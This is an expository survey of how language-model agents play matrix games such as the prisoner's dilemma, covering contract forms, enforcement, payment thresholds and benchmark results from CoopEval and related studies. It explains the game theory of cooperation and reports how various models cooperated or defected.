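# Contracts and cooperation between language-model agents in matrix games

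## The games, the players and the kinds of contract

A contract between language-model agents is a set of terms they accept before playing a game, fixing what each will do or pay. A language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an agent when it acts on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. When two agents have different owners, each pursues its owner's interest, which can leave both owners worse off than an agreement would have. Researchers study this problem mostly in matrix games, in which all players choose an action at once and a table gives the payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma.

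### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cooperation between language models, uses the following version of the game. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff in points, and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

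Cooperating means choosing the action that benefits the group but leaves the player worse off. Here, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting means choosing the action that benefits the player but leaves the group worse off.

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning it does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. A weakly dominant action never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better. Player 2 has the same payoffs, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each.

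Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. When both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. When both defect, neither can gain by switching.

An outcome is mutually advantageous if it gives every player more than they would get without agreement, which is 1 each. Mutual cooperation meets this condition. If only one player defects, the outcome isn't mutually advantageous because the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, although their total is higher than it would be without agreement. A contract that raises the total may therefore still leave one signatory worse off.

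### Four other games

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two players, two actions and symmetric payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues add three more dilemmas and one game that is not quite a dilemma.

In the **public goods game**, each of three players has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. Keeping the point is the dominant strategy because a player gets back only half of each point contributed, yet everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The game tests whether players still cooperate when they have several partners and a contract requires everyone to sign.

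In the **trust game**, the players have different roles. An investor has already given a partner $1 and decides whether to give $4 more. Without seeing that decision, the partner chooses whether to share the proceeds, which are four times the investment. Only the partner has a dominant action, which is to keep everything. The investor should invest the $4 if the partner will share and hold back otherwise, so the game tests whether a player can reason about the other's incentives.

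In the **traveler's dilemma**, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller receives that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives the lower price minus 2. If one seller names 5, the other can earn 6 by naming 4, and the same reasoning repeats at 4 and at 3 until both name 2. The game tests a longer chain of reasoning and allows partial cooperation.

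The **stag hunt** removes the temptation to defect against a partner who cooperates. Each of two hunters chooses between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, but both hunters do better with the stag. A model that fails in this game therefore fails at coordinating.

### How a language model plays

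A language model plays by reading a prompt and writing a reply. The CoopEval prompt describes a decision-making game with another player, gives the model the objective of maximising its total points, and lists the payoffs for each combination of actions. It uses the neutral labels A0 and A1 for the actions and does not name the game, because a model may have memorised advice about the "prisoner's dilemma" from its training text. In a sample reply that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma after going through the four payoffs.

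The model gives a percentage for each action, and a program draws one action using those percentages, because earlier work found that language models are bad at acting randomly. Most of the models in CoopEval are also told to think step by step before they answer, which leaves a written record of their reasoning. One version of Gemini 3 Flash must answer without explanation.

The payoff table describes a dilemma only if the points capture everything the player cares about. A model that gives some weight to the other player's points is in effect playing a game with different payoffs. Experimenters therefore tell the models to care about their own points, though some prompts are more forceful than others. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tell each model that it is "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score". Some of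 the defection under such a prompt is obedience, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's natural disposition. It would also be a mistake to compare defection rates across experiments without checking what goals the models were given.

A **one-shot game** is played once. In a **repeated game**, the same players meet for several rounds and remember earlier ones, so a player can respond to a defection in the next round. CoopEval tells the models that another round will follow with a probability of 80 per cent, which makes five rounds on average, and shows them what everybody did in the last three. The ending is uncertain because if both players knew which round was the last, defecting would be dominant in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. CoopEval actually runs 15 rounds every time and weights each by the chance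 that play would have reached it, which avoids the noise of random stopping.

In **self-play** a model plays a copy of itself, and in **cross-play** it plays a different model. Tewolde and colleagues test every match-up of six models. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues have models play repeated two-player games against one another, against human-like strategies and against people. Wyse and colleagues rely mainly on self-play, with a smaller set of mixed pairs. Self-play needs fewer match-ups and its results are easier to interpret, but two copies with the same prompt tend to reason alike, so self-play gives little idea of how a cooperative model fares against one that exploits it.

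### Two ways to measure cooperation

The **cooperation rate** is the share of decisions in which players chose the cooperative action. The **normalised score** starts from payoffs instead. It rescales them so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 what everyone gets if all cooperate:

normalised score = (payoff − payoff if all defect) ÷ (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the normalised score is the payoff minus 1. A lone defector scores 2 and a lone cooperator −1, so individual scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over both players, the normalised score in this table always equals the cooperation rate, but a single model's score can differ from its own cooperation rate. For example, a model that always defects against a partner who cooperates half the time gets 3 points in half the games and 1 in the rest. Its average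 payoff is 2 and its normalised score is 1, the same as for a model that always cooperates with a partner who does likewise.

In the trust game, if the investor hands over everything and the partner keeps it all, the investor ends with 0 and the partner with 20. If the partner had shared, each would have had 10. The average is the same, so the pair still gets a perfect normalised score of 1, although the investor would have had 4 by trusting less. A high average score is therefore evidence that the players created value together, but the separate payoffs are needed to tell whether both benefited.

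### Four properties of a contract

Contracts in these experiments differ in form, content, author and enforcement. Experimenters often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in cooperation.

**Form** is how the players record the terms. Wyse and colleagues describe a range from scribbles on a napkin through pages of legal prose to code. Four useful points on that range are free text, templates, structured data and code. Free text is whatever the players write. A template is ordinary language with fixed parts to fill in. In Schiavone's *Use Your Words*, agents negotiate contracts of this kind, with a set of essential elements that every contract must contain. Structured data reduces the terms to labelled values, and code turns them into instructions. Free text and templates are natural-language contracts, which somebody must interpret in order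 to apply, whereas structured data and code are programmatic contracts, which a computer applies without interpretation.

The **content** of a contract can concern actions ("we both choose A0") or payments ("whoever chooses A1 pays"). An action contract, if enforced, removes the choice, while a payment contract leaves each player free to defect but changes what defecting earns. The payment needed to deter defection can be calculated from the payoff table. Wyse and colleagues test both kinds in CT-Bench, a longer game in which two players cross a board of coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. Some of their contracts specify which squares one player will pay for on the other's behalf, and others specify how many points a player hands over on reaching the goal.

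A contract's **author** is whoever decides its terms. In CoopEval, each model proposes a contract, and all the models vote for as many proposals as they approve of, with ties broken at random. Each model then decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign. In CT-Bench, the two players bargain for up to eight turns. For programmatic contracts, a judge model, which is a separate language model that doesn't play the game, then writes up what they agreed, and both players must confirm its summary. Designing good terms and acting sensibly under them are different skills, so a model that cooperates under a contract may only be responding well to terms that a more capable model wrote.

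**Enforcement** is whatever makes the terms take effect even if a player would rather break them. A contract may have none, in which case its promises are what game theorists call cheap talk, messages before play that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. Defecting is then still dominant, and a player who keeps the promise does so for a reason outside the payoff table. A judge model can also enforce the terms. In one version of CT-Bench, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and rules on whether the agreement covers the proposed move. The third option is a program that applies the terms automatically. CoopEval adjusts the final points by the agreed payments, so no player can withhold them.

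CT-Bench shows how the four properties can be confounded. Two of its contracts have the same content, which is who pays for which square. One is a data object that a program executes, and the other is the raw text of a conversation that a judge interprets. Only the data version also comes with a written summary that both players have confirmed and can consult for the rest of the game. A comparison of the two therefore can't show whether a difference in the players' scores comes from the form, the reader or the moment of confirmation.

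### One agreement in four forms

In one agreement for the prisoner's dilemma, whoever defects gives the other player 2 points. Here it is in each form, with A0 meaning cooperate and A1 meaning defect.

| Form | The agreement | What still needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Whoever defects pays the other 2 points." | Which action counts as defecting; whether the promise covers one round or all of them; what happens if both defect |
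| Template | Parties: Players 1 and 2. Breach: choosing A1. Remedy: 2 points to the other party. Duration: one round. | What counts as "choosing"; any case for which the template has no field |
| Structured data | `{"A0": 0, "A1": -2}` | Nothing, once the rules of the game define the numbers |
| Code | `if action == "A1": pay(other, 2)` | Nothing, once somebody has defined `pay` and `other` |

Some of these gaps are harmless. If both players defect, it makes no difference whether both pay or neither does, because the payments cancel. Other gaps do matter. A CoopEval player submits percentages, so the program may draw A1 for a model that put 90 per cent on A0. A reader of the free text could argue either way about whether that model defected, and the word "choosing" in the template does not help much. With three players, as in the public goods game, "pays the other 2 points" could mean 2 points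 to each or 2 in total.

The data object in the table follows CoopEval's own format, which settles these questions by rule. A negative number means that the player gives up that many points in total, which are split equally among the other players, and the contract applies to the action that the program drew. The format has one number per action and no place for a condition such as "unless you defected last time", whereas code can express any condition its author thinks of. Neither form guarantees that the terms match what the players intended. For example, a misplaced minus sign would reward players for defecting, and the computer would apply it as written.

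Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, distinguish two ways a contract can be incomplete. Its terms may leave conduct open, so that several courses of action would comply, or they may be impossible to satisfy in a situation nobody foresaw. Even the small agreement above can have the second problem. When both players defect, each holds 1 point and owes 2. If they must pay in turn from the points they hold, the first player can't pay. If the debts offset each other, neither has to pay. CoopEval avoids the question by adding up the points at the end. In CT-Bench, a player's score drops to 0 if they can't deliver a chip that a programmatic contract requires.

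In a matrix game, there are fairly few ways for a contract's wording to fail. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, and careful players could list them in a sentence or two. No list could be complete for the supply contracts that Sajja and colleagues study, which run over several weeks with changing prices, spoiled stock and lost deliveries. The judge in CT-Bench also had more to keep track of than a four-cell table. It once let a player onto a square that the agreement did not cover, apparently by confusing it with a neighbouring one, though such errors were rare, at 3 in 1,155 approved moves.

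## How a contract should change the best choice

Suppose both players in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma have accepted a payment contract under which whoever defects pays the other θ points (the Greek letter theta, standing for whatever number they agree on). A lone defector's 3 points become 3 − θ, and the cooperator's 0 becomes θ:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | θ, 3 − θ |
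| **Player 1 defects** | 3 − θ, θ | 1, 1 |

Neither player pays after mutual cooperation, and the two payments cancel after mutual defection. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − θ by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets θ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when θ is more than 1, so it is then strictly dominant.

The two thresholds match because, without a contract, defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the other player does. The payment a player receives depends only on the other's action, so it doesn't affect which action is better for that player. Cooperating is therefore better whenever the payment a player must make for defecting is more than 1 point.

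A payment of exactly 1 is not quite enough to rule out mutual defection. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, begin with this same game, with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and a transfer of 1. The transfer makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium, but each player is indifferent between the two actions, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If θ is above 1, a player who signs and cooperates is sure to get more than the 1 point they would have had without an agreement. If θ is 2, a cooperator gets 2 points whatever the other player does.

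Rewarding cooperation by θ gives the same table as fining defection by θ. If each player who cooperates receives θ from the other, the payments cancel when both cooperate, nobody pays when both defect, and a lone cooperator again ends with θ and a lone defector with 3 − θ. The two tables also match with three players if each payment is split equally among the others. Describing a payment as a fine or as a reward should therefore make no difference to the choice of a player who counts only points, though it might affect a language model's choice.

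The same calculation gives the payments needed in CoopEval's other dilemmas:

| Game | Who pays, and for what | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Either player, for defecting | More than 1 |
| Public goods game | Any player, for keeping the point | More than 0.5 |
| Trust game | The partner, for keeping the proceeds | More than 10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Either seller, for naming less than 5 | More than 2 for naming 4; more than 3 for naming 3 or 2 |

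In the trust game, only the partner needs a penalty. Once the partner is sure to share, the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back. In the traveler's dilemma, a charge of just over 1 for naming 4 would make 5 a best reply to 5, but a seller who expected the other to name 4 would still undercut. Making 5 dominant takes three numbers, and finding them means checking every pair of prices. A model that has learned that "2 points" solves the prisoner's dilemma would write a useless contract for the trust game.

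### Getting both players to sign

A contract has to be accepted before it changes anything. Suppose that the contract takes effect only if both players sign, and that both know they will cooperate under it and defect without it. The decision to sign is then a game of its own:

| | Player 2 signs | Player 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 signs** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 rejects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

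Signing is weakly dominant because a player who signs gains a point if the other player also signs and loses nothing if they don't. Both players signing is an equilibrium, but both rejecting is also one, since neither gains anything by signing alone. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the cooperation mechanisms they test, including contracts.

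But this bad equilibrium is much more fragile than the one in the original dilemma. A player who thinks there is any chance the other will sign does better by signing, and the expected gain in points equals that chance. With three players, the contract takes effect only if all three sign. If each of the other two independently signs 90 per cent of the time, a player who signs will see the contract take effect 81 per cent of the time.

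### What repetition can do without a contract

Repeating the game can also make cooperation worthwhile, without anyone to enforce payments. Let δ (delta) be the probability that another round follows. Under a strategy known as **grim trigger**, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Against an opponent who uses it, the expected totals are:

- cooperating throughout: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ)
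- defecting from now on: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round, so the expected number of later rounds must be at least 1. CoopEval sets δ to 0.8, well above this threshold, so the expected total is 10 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

The models in CoopEval see only the last three rounds. Even if punishment lasted only three rounds, the expected loss would be 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 points, more than the gain of 1 point.

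Repetition does not make cooperation dominant. Constant defection still earns the most points against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, and cooperating in the first round against one who always defects just loses a point. Grim trigger works only if a player believes the other will respond to defection. An enforced payment contract works in a single round and requires no such belief, because cooperating is better whichever action the other player takes. However, it needs somebody who can observe the actions and transfer the points.

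### A theorem covering both

Tewolde and colleagues prove a result (Theorem 1) that applies to repetition, contracts and two other mechanisms. If some combination of actions in a matrix game gives every player strictly more than a Nash equilibrium does, then adding any one of these mechanisms allows the better payoffs to be reached in a **subgame perfect equilibrium**. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' plans are also best replies to one another from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats.

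The other two mechanisms are mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan, and a form of reputation in which players meet new partners and see detailed histories. The theorem requires a high enough chance of another round for repetition and reputation, but only one round for mediation and contracts.

The proof for contracts uses a contract in which every player who performs their part of the better combination collects M points from each of the others, where M is more than any player could gain by switching actions. All players propose this contract, vote for no other, accept it if it wins, and then perform their part. If a different contract wins or somebody refuses to sign, they reject the contract and play the original equilibrium.

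Working backward from the last stage shows that nobody gains by departing from the plan. With *n* players and the contract in force, a player who performs receives M × (*n* − 1) from the others. What the player owes them depends only on their actions, so performing is strictly dominant. When everybody performs, the payments cancel and each player gets the payoff of the better combination, which is higher than in the original equilibrium, so each wants to sign. Knowing this, each also wants to vote for the contract and propose it. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, this contract is the reward for cooperation with M in place of θ.

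A contract can also produce payoffs that no combination of actions in the original game offers. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses between an action that pays them 0 and lets the other player earn 10, and an action that pays them 1 and the other player nothing. Without a contract, the first player takes the 1 point. If the other player commits to paying 5 for the first action, both can end with 5. Repeating the original game could not produce that result in any single round, because repetition doesn't let players transfer points.

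Theorem 1 proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. It also gives no reason to expect one mechanism to outperform another, so the large differences CoopEval found between mechanisms must come from how well the models handled each one.

### When each player makes offers alone

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows why the acceptance stage matters. In its model, which has no such stage, both players simultaneously announce payments they will make for particular combinations of actions. Each announcement binds the player who makes it, without the other player's consent, and then both play the game.

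Their main example is a contribution game with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets −1 and the other player 4. If each offers the other 2 points for contributing, contributing becomes weakly dominant, but Player 1 can then gain by changing their own offer. Player 1 instead promises to pay Player 2 slightly more than 1 point for every contribution, whoever makes it. Player 1 would still receive 2 points for contributing, but would pay out slightly more than 1 and lose at least 1 in the original game, so Player 1 doesn't contribute. Player 2 then gets slightly more than 0 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so Player 2 contributes alone and Player 1 gets almost 3 instead of 2.

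Both players can reason this way, so the cooperative pair of offers is not stable. Jackson and Wilkie test an outcome by comparing each player's payoff with what that player could secure if they alone could make offers. In this game, each player could secure 3. The two can never get more than 4 in total, so no outcome gives both at least 3.

Whether this happens depends on the exact payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie find that cooperation can survive in another version of the dilemma, where players get 3 each if both contribute, 1 each if neither does, and 4 and 0 if only one does. Tewolde and colleagues cite their work as showing that unilateral payments fail in the prisoner's dilemma, but that claim is too broad. In CoopEval's own table, a player can pay the other just over 1 point to cooperate and get 3 by defecting. That leaves just under 2, which is no more than mutual cooperation gives, so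 cooperation barely passes the test.

A promise of payment can act as a threat and lower the players' total payoff, even if the payment is never made. Geffner and colleagues describe a version of the game of chicken in which each driver swerves or goes straight. The highest total is 3 points, reached when Player 1 swerves and gets 1 while Player 2 goes straight and gets 2. Suppose Player 1 promises to pay Player 2 20 points in exactly that case. Player 1 would then lose 19 points by swerving if Player 2 went straight, so Player 1 is certain to go straight. Player 2 has to swerve to avoid a crash. Player 1 gets 2 points and Player 2 gets none, which reduces the total to 2.

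Joint acceptance removes this kind of manipulation by giving each player a veto. Geffner and colleagues analyse a vote, held after all the offers are in, to keep or cancel all of them, so any player who would do worse than in the original game can vote to cancel. They show that the players can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. Players can still fail to agree because each may prefer a different division, so Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split.

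Geffner and colleagues consider a veto over other people's binding promises unrealistic, so they propose a gradual procedure instead. Players promise small amounts, subject to a cap, over many rounds, and continue only if everyone agrees. In one of their games, the players get 0 each in equilibrium but could get 10 and −3 by switching together. Player 1 promises Player 2 one more point each round for switching, so after six rounds switching together gives them 4 and 3. If anyone departs from the schedule, the players stop and play the original equilibrium. The cap keeps each step too small to destroy that equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains credible. Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough cap works in any finite game if the original equilibrium is robust to small changes in payoffs.

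Jackson and Wilkie show that cooperation also becomes supportable in the two-player dilemmas above when a third player, who has no actions and no stake in the game, can hold conditional deposits. They warn that after two players sign a joint contract, either may still gain from making a further unilateral offer that undoes part of it, so the players may need to agree that no other contracts between them will count. CoopEval's rules implicitly exclude other contracts, since a single contract wins the vote and nobody can add to it.

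### Who gets the gains

Who makes the proposal affects how the players divide the gains. Suppose Player 1 makes a single offer in the prisoner's dilemma and Player 2 can only accept or reject it. A self-interested Player 2 accepts any offer worth more than 1. Player 1 can therefore propose that both cooperate, with heavy penalties for defecting, and that Player 2 transfer nearly a point to Player 1. Player 1 then gets almost 3 and Player 2 just over 1, so nearly all the benefit goes to Player 1. Mutual rejection is no longer an equilibrium, because Player 1 can always make an offer that Player 2 strictly prefers to accept.

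In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Tewolde and colleagues cite this work for the same trade-off: some forms of contracting rule out every equilibrium below the highest total payoff, but can leave the players with very unequal shares.

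People do not always accept such terms. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which one player could offer another a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, binding offers should strongly favour the proposer, and responders should accept them. Binding payments reduced conflict, but the offers were more equal than predicted and responders rejected 30 per cent of them. The game wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't apply the rejection rate directly to one. The results still suggest that an agent acting for a person might refuse a profitable contract because the terms seem unfair, particularly if the agent has learned its habits from human writing.

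### Promises and unreliable enforcement

An unenforced contract is cheap talk, so defecting still gains 1 point no matter how detailed the promises are. A self-interested player would make the promise whether or not they meant to keep it, so it gives the other player no useful information. Tewolde and colleagues therefore leave cheap talk out of their list of mechanisms that can resolve social dilemmas.

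Talk can still help in games where keeping a promise is already in a player's interest. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag wants to hunt it too, so a conversation may settle which equilibrium they play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players could agree in words to use grim trigger, so that the threat of future defection gives each a reason to cooperate. An experiment in which unenforced agreements work in repeated play is therefore not evidence that the players value keeping their word.

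If breaking a promise feels as bad to a player as losing more than 1 point, cooperation becomes dominant for that player, just as it would with a payment above 1. But a player who keeps their word when their partner doesn't still ends up with 0, whereas an enforced payment would have compensated them.

Enforcement can also be unreliable, especially when a judge has to interpret the terms. Let *q* be the probability that a defector has to pay and *r* the probability that a cooperator has to pay by mistake. Defecting gains 1 point and raises the expected payment by (*q* − *r*)θ, so cooperation is dominant when:

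(*q* − *r*)θ > 1

With θ at 2, a judge who catches 90 per cent of defections and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of cooperators is reliable enough, since the difference between the two rates, 0.8, multiplied by 2 is 1.6. A judge who catches 70 per cent and wrongly penalises 25 per cent is not, since 0.45 × 2 is only 0.9. A larger payment can make up for some unreliability, but only if the judge is more likely to penalise defectors than cooperators. If a worded contract and a coded one contain the same payment, the choice between them matters to a self-interested player only if one is applied more accurately than the other.

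### Terms that leave something out

Even a perfectly enforced contract can't reward or penalize conduct it doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) applied the economic and legal idea of incomplete contracts to AI alignment. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to argue that contracts between AI agents will sometimes be insufficient, however well they are designed.

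In the model, the world can be in one of several states, but a contract can distinguish only groups of states, so it applies the same rule to every state in a group. This is a problem when no single combination of actions is best in all of those states. For example, if fish reproduce quickly in some years and slowly in others, and a fishing agreement can't refer to the rate, any fixed catch limit will be too low in good years or too high in bad ones.

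Their central theorem is that the **cooperation gap** is above zero for every available contract if strict incontractibility holds. The gap is the expected difference between the best possible total payoff and the best total that self-interested players can reach in equilibrium. Strict incontractibility means that, under every available contract, there is a positive probability of a state in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. The theorem follows almost immediately from this condition, because the players must fall short of the best total in those states and can't exceed it in the others. The main question is therefore whether the condition holds in a given setting.

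Huang and colleagues' result doesn't hold in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with enforced payments, where the contract can refer to every action that matters and any θ above 1 brings about the best outcome. They acknowledge that their result doesn't apply when contracts can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider such settings unrealistic. That is plausible for business between companies, but a standard matrix game is such a setting.

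Their proposed remedy is to change what the agents care about. A prosocial agent in their model maximises its own payoff plus λ (lambda) times the total payoff of all players. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the total by 1, so cooperation becomes dominant when λ is more than 1. An agent with such a λ cares about the other player's points more than half as much as its own. It cooperates without a contract, and it will also do the right thing in situations a contract doesn't cover.

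#### A test with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues test the argument by adding hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each player chooses whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort, but a contract can refer only to cooperation. Five models played 30 scenarios of each game five times under each condition. Some were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some were told neither. In some games they played without communicating. In others they first discussed and voted on a written contract that they knew nobody would enforce. In the rest they first agreed a contract, which a separate model turned into code and a program enforced.

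The average scores for reaching the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, out of 100, were:

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced text | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The top row fits the theory reasonably well. With unenforced text contracts, four of the five selfish models scored zero, and the average of 10.4 comes entirely from GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 52. Enforced code raised cooperation to 82 per cent, but the models often cooperated with low effort, so they reached the best joint outcome much less often. Under coded contracts, they fell about 60 percentage points short of prosocial agents. In the ordinary game without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points and no longer statistically significant. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from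 hidden effort, which the contract couldn't cover.

The middle row is harder to explain. Models with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise did as well with unenforced text as with enforced code. Huang and colleagues estimate λ from the models' play in the ordinary games without contracts, and their estimates are close to zero for all of the five models except GPT-4o. Such a small fixed concern for others can't account for a jump from 9 to 89. The models may treat an agreement as an instruction to follow, or the discussion may have changed how they understood the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the players without a contract had no discussion.

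The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because models instructed to maximise the group's total are aiming for the outcome that the score measures. The instruction also offers little protection when agents have different owners. Huang and colleagues note that one selfish agent can exploit prosocial ones, so the agents would need a way to verify each other's preferences before relying on them.

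They also ran a longer fishing game, in which enforced contracts could do harm. When the fish reproduced at a fixed rate, coded contracts lowered the group's total gain by about 28 compared with no contract, while unenforced text raised it by about 32. The models had set catch limits far below what the stock could sustain, and the program enforced them. When a coded contract was demonstrably inefficient, the models renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. The contract could have expressed the best rule here, but the models chose poor terms.

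### Predictions for each kind of contract

For self-interested players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the theory gives the following predictions:

| Contract | Predicted choice | What could prevent cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced text | Defect, whatever the wording | Nothing in the payoffs supports cooperation |
| Text applied by a judge | Cooperate if (*q* − *r*)θ is more than 1 | Ambiguous terms or an inaccurate judge |
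| Automatic payments | Sign, then cooperate if θ is more than 1 | Mutual rejection or a payment that is too small |
| Enforced promise to cooperate | Sign, after which the player has no choice to make | Mutual rejection |
| Programs that can read each other | Cooperation is possible in equilibrium | Defection remains an equilibrium too |

The last row covers program games, in which players commit to a strategy instead of a payment. Geffner and colleagues note that these commitments also allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

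A self-interested player should act the same way under a prose contract and a code contract if both contain the same payments and are enforced equally reliably. If players in an experiment act differently under the two, the difference would have to come from the terms they wrote, the accuracy of enforcement, or a model that responds to something other than its points. Unenforced contracts best test the last possibility, because a player who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without enforcement lowers its own payoff.

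## How language models play without a contract

Measuring how much a contract helps requires knowing how the same models play without one. In recent experiments without contracts, cooperation ranged from almost none to complete. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from the set-up: the goal in the prompt, whether the same players will meet again, and who the opponents are.

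### CoopEval's players and match-ups

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested six model configurations. Five use models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The sixth is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up three times, including each model against itself. They acknowledge that three games are too few to show how any one pair behaves, so they rely on averages over many pairings. A model's average therefore depends on its opponents, and the same model would score differently in a pool with more cooperative ones.

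### One-shot games

Across the four one-shot dilemmas, the average normalised score was 0.072, barely above the score of 0 that agents would get if they all defected. The five configurations from 2025 almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80 per cent of the time.

Even 0.072 overstates how cooperative the newer models were. If GPT-4o cooperated half the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the other five models never did, one decision in twelve would be cooperative, for an average score of 0.083. The measured score was 0.097, so GPT-4o alone could account for most of it.

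GPT-4o's cooperation also explains why the defectors scored above zero. A constant defector gets 3 points instead of 1 whenever GPT-4o cooperates. It meets GPT-4o in one game in six, so it should average about 1.17 points, which is what GPT-5.2 and the non-reasoning Gemini got. GPT-4o averaged 0.72, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues found replies in which GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action but still spread its choice over several actions to "stay unpredictable", which suggests a strategic mistake more than kindness. Randomizing helps in rock-paper-scissors, but it only loses points in a game with a dominant action.

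Earlier studies by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues linked defection to training models to reason at length. In CoopEval, Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning Gemini defected too, so such training can't be the whole explanation. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning produced by earlier ones. Apart from a few replies by the reasoning version of Gemini, the models' explanations contained no appeal to trust or the common good.

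Some failures occurred even when the models had no temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, they averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium.

### Repeated games

When the same players met repeatedly, the average score rose to 0.587. The rise was very uneven:

| Game | One-shot score | Repeated score |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 |
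| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 |

CoopEval's 80 per cent chance of another round is enough to support full cooperation in all four games, so the low scores reflect how the models played. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate against. A group of three has trouble recovering from this because the only way to punish a free-rider is to stop contributing, which also hurts the member who did nothing wrong.

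Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent and the visible history from two to four rounds. Average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 points. All these settings lie well above the theoretical threshold for cooperation, so a self-interested player has no reason to react to the changes. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would stop cooperating if the chance of another round fell below that threshold.

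The prompt also told the models that the other players would see their actions in future rounds and that this "may influence their decisions". The models therefore did not have to work out for themselves why cooperating might benefit them.

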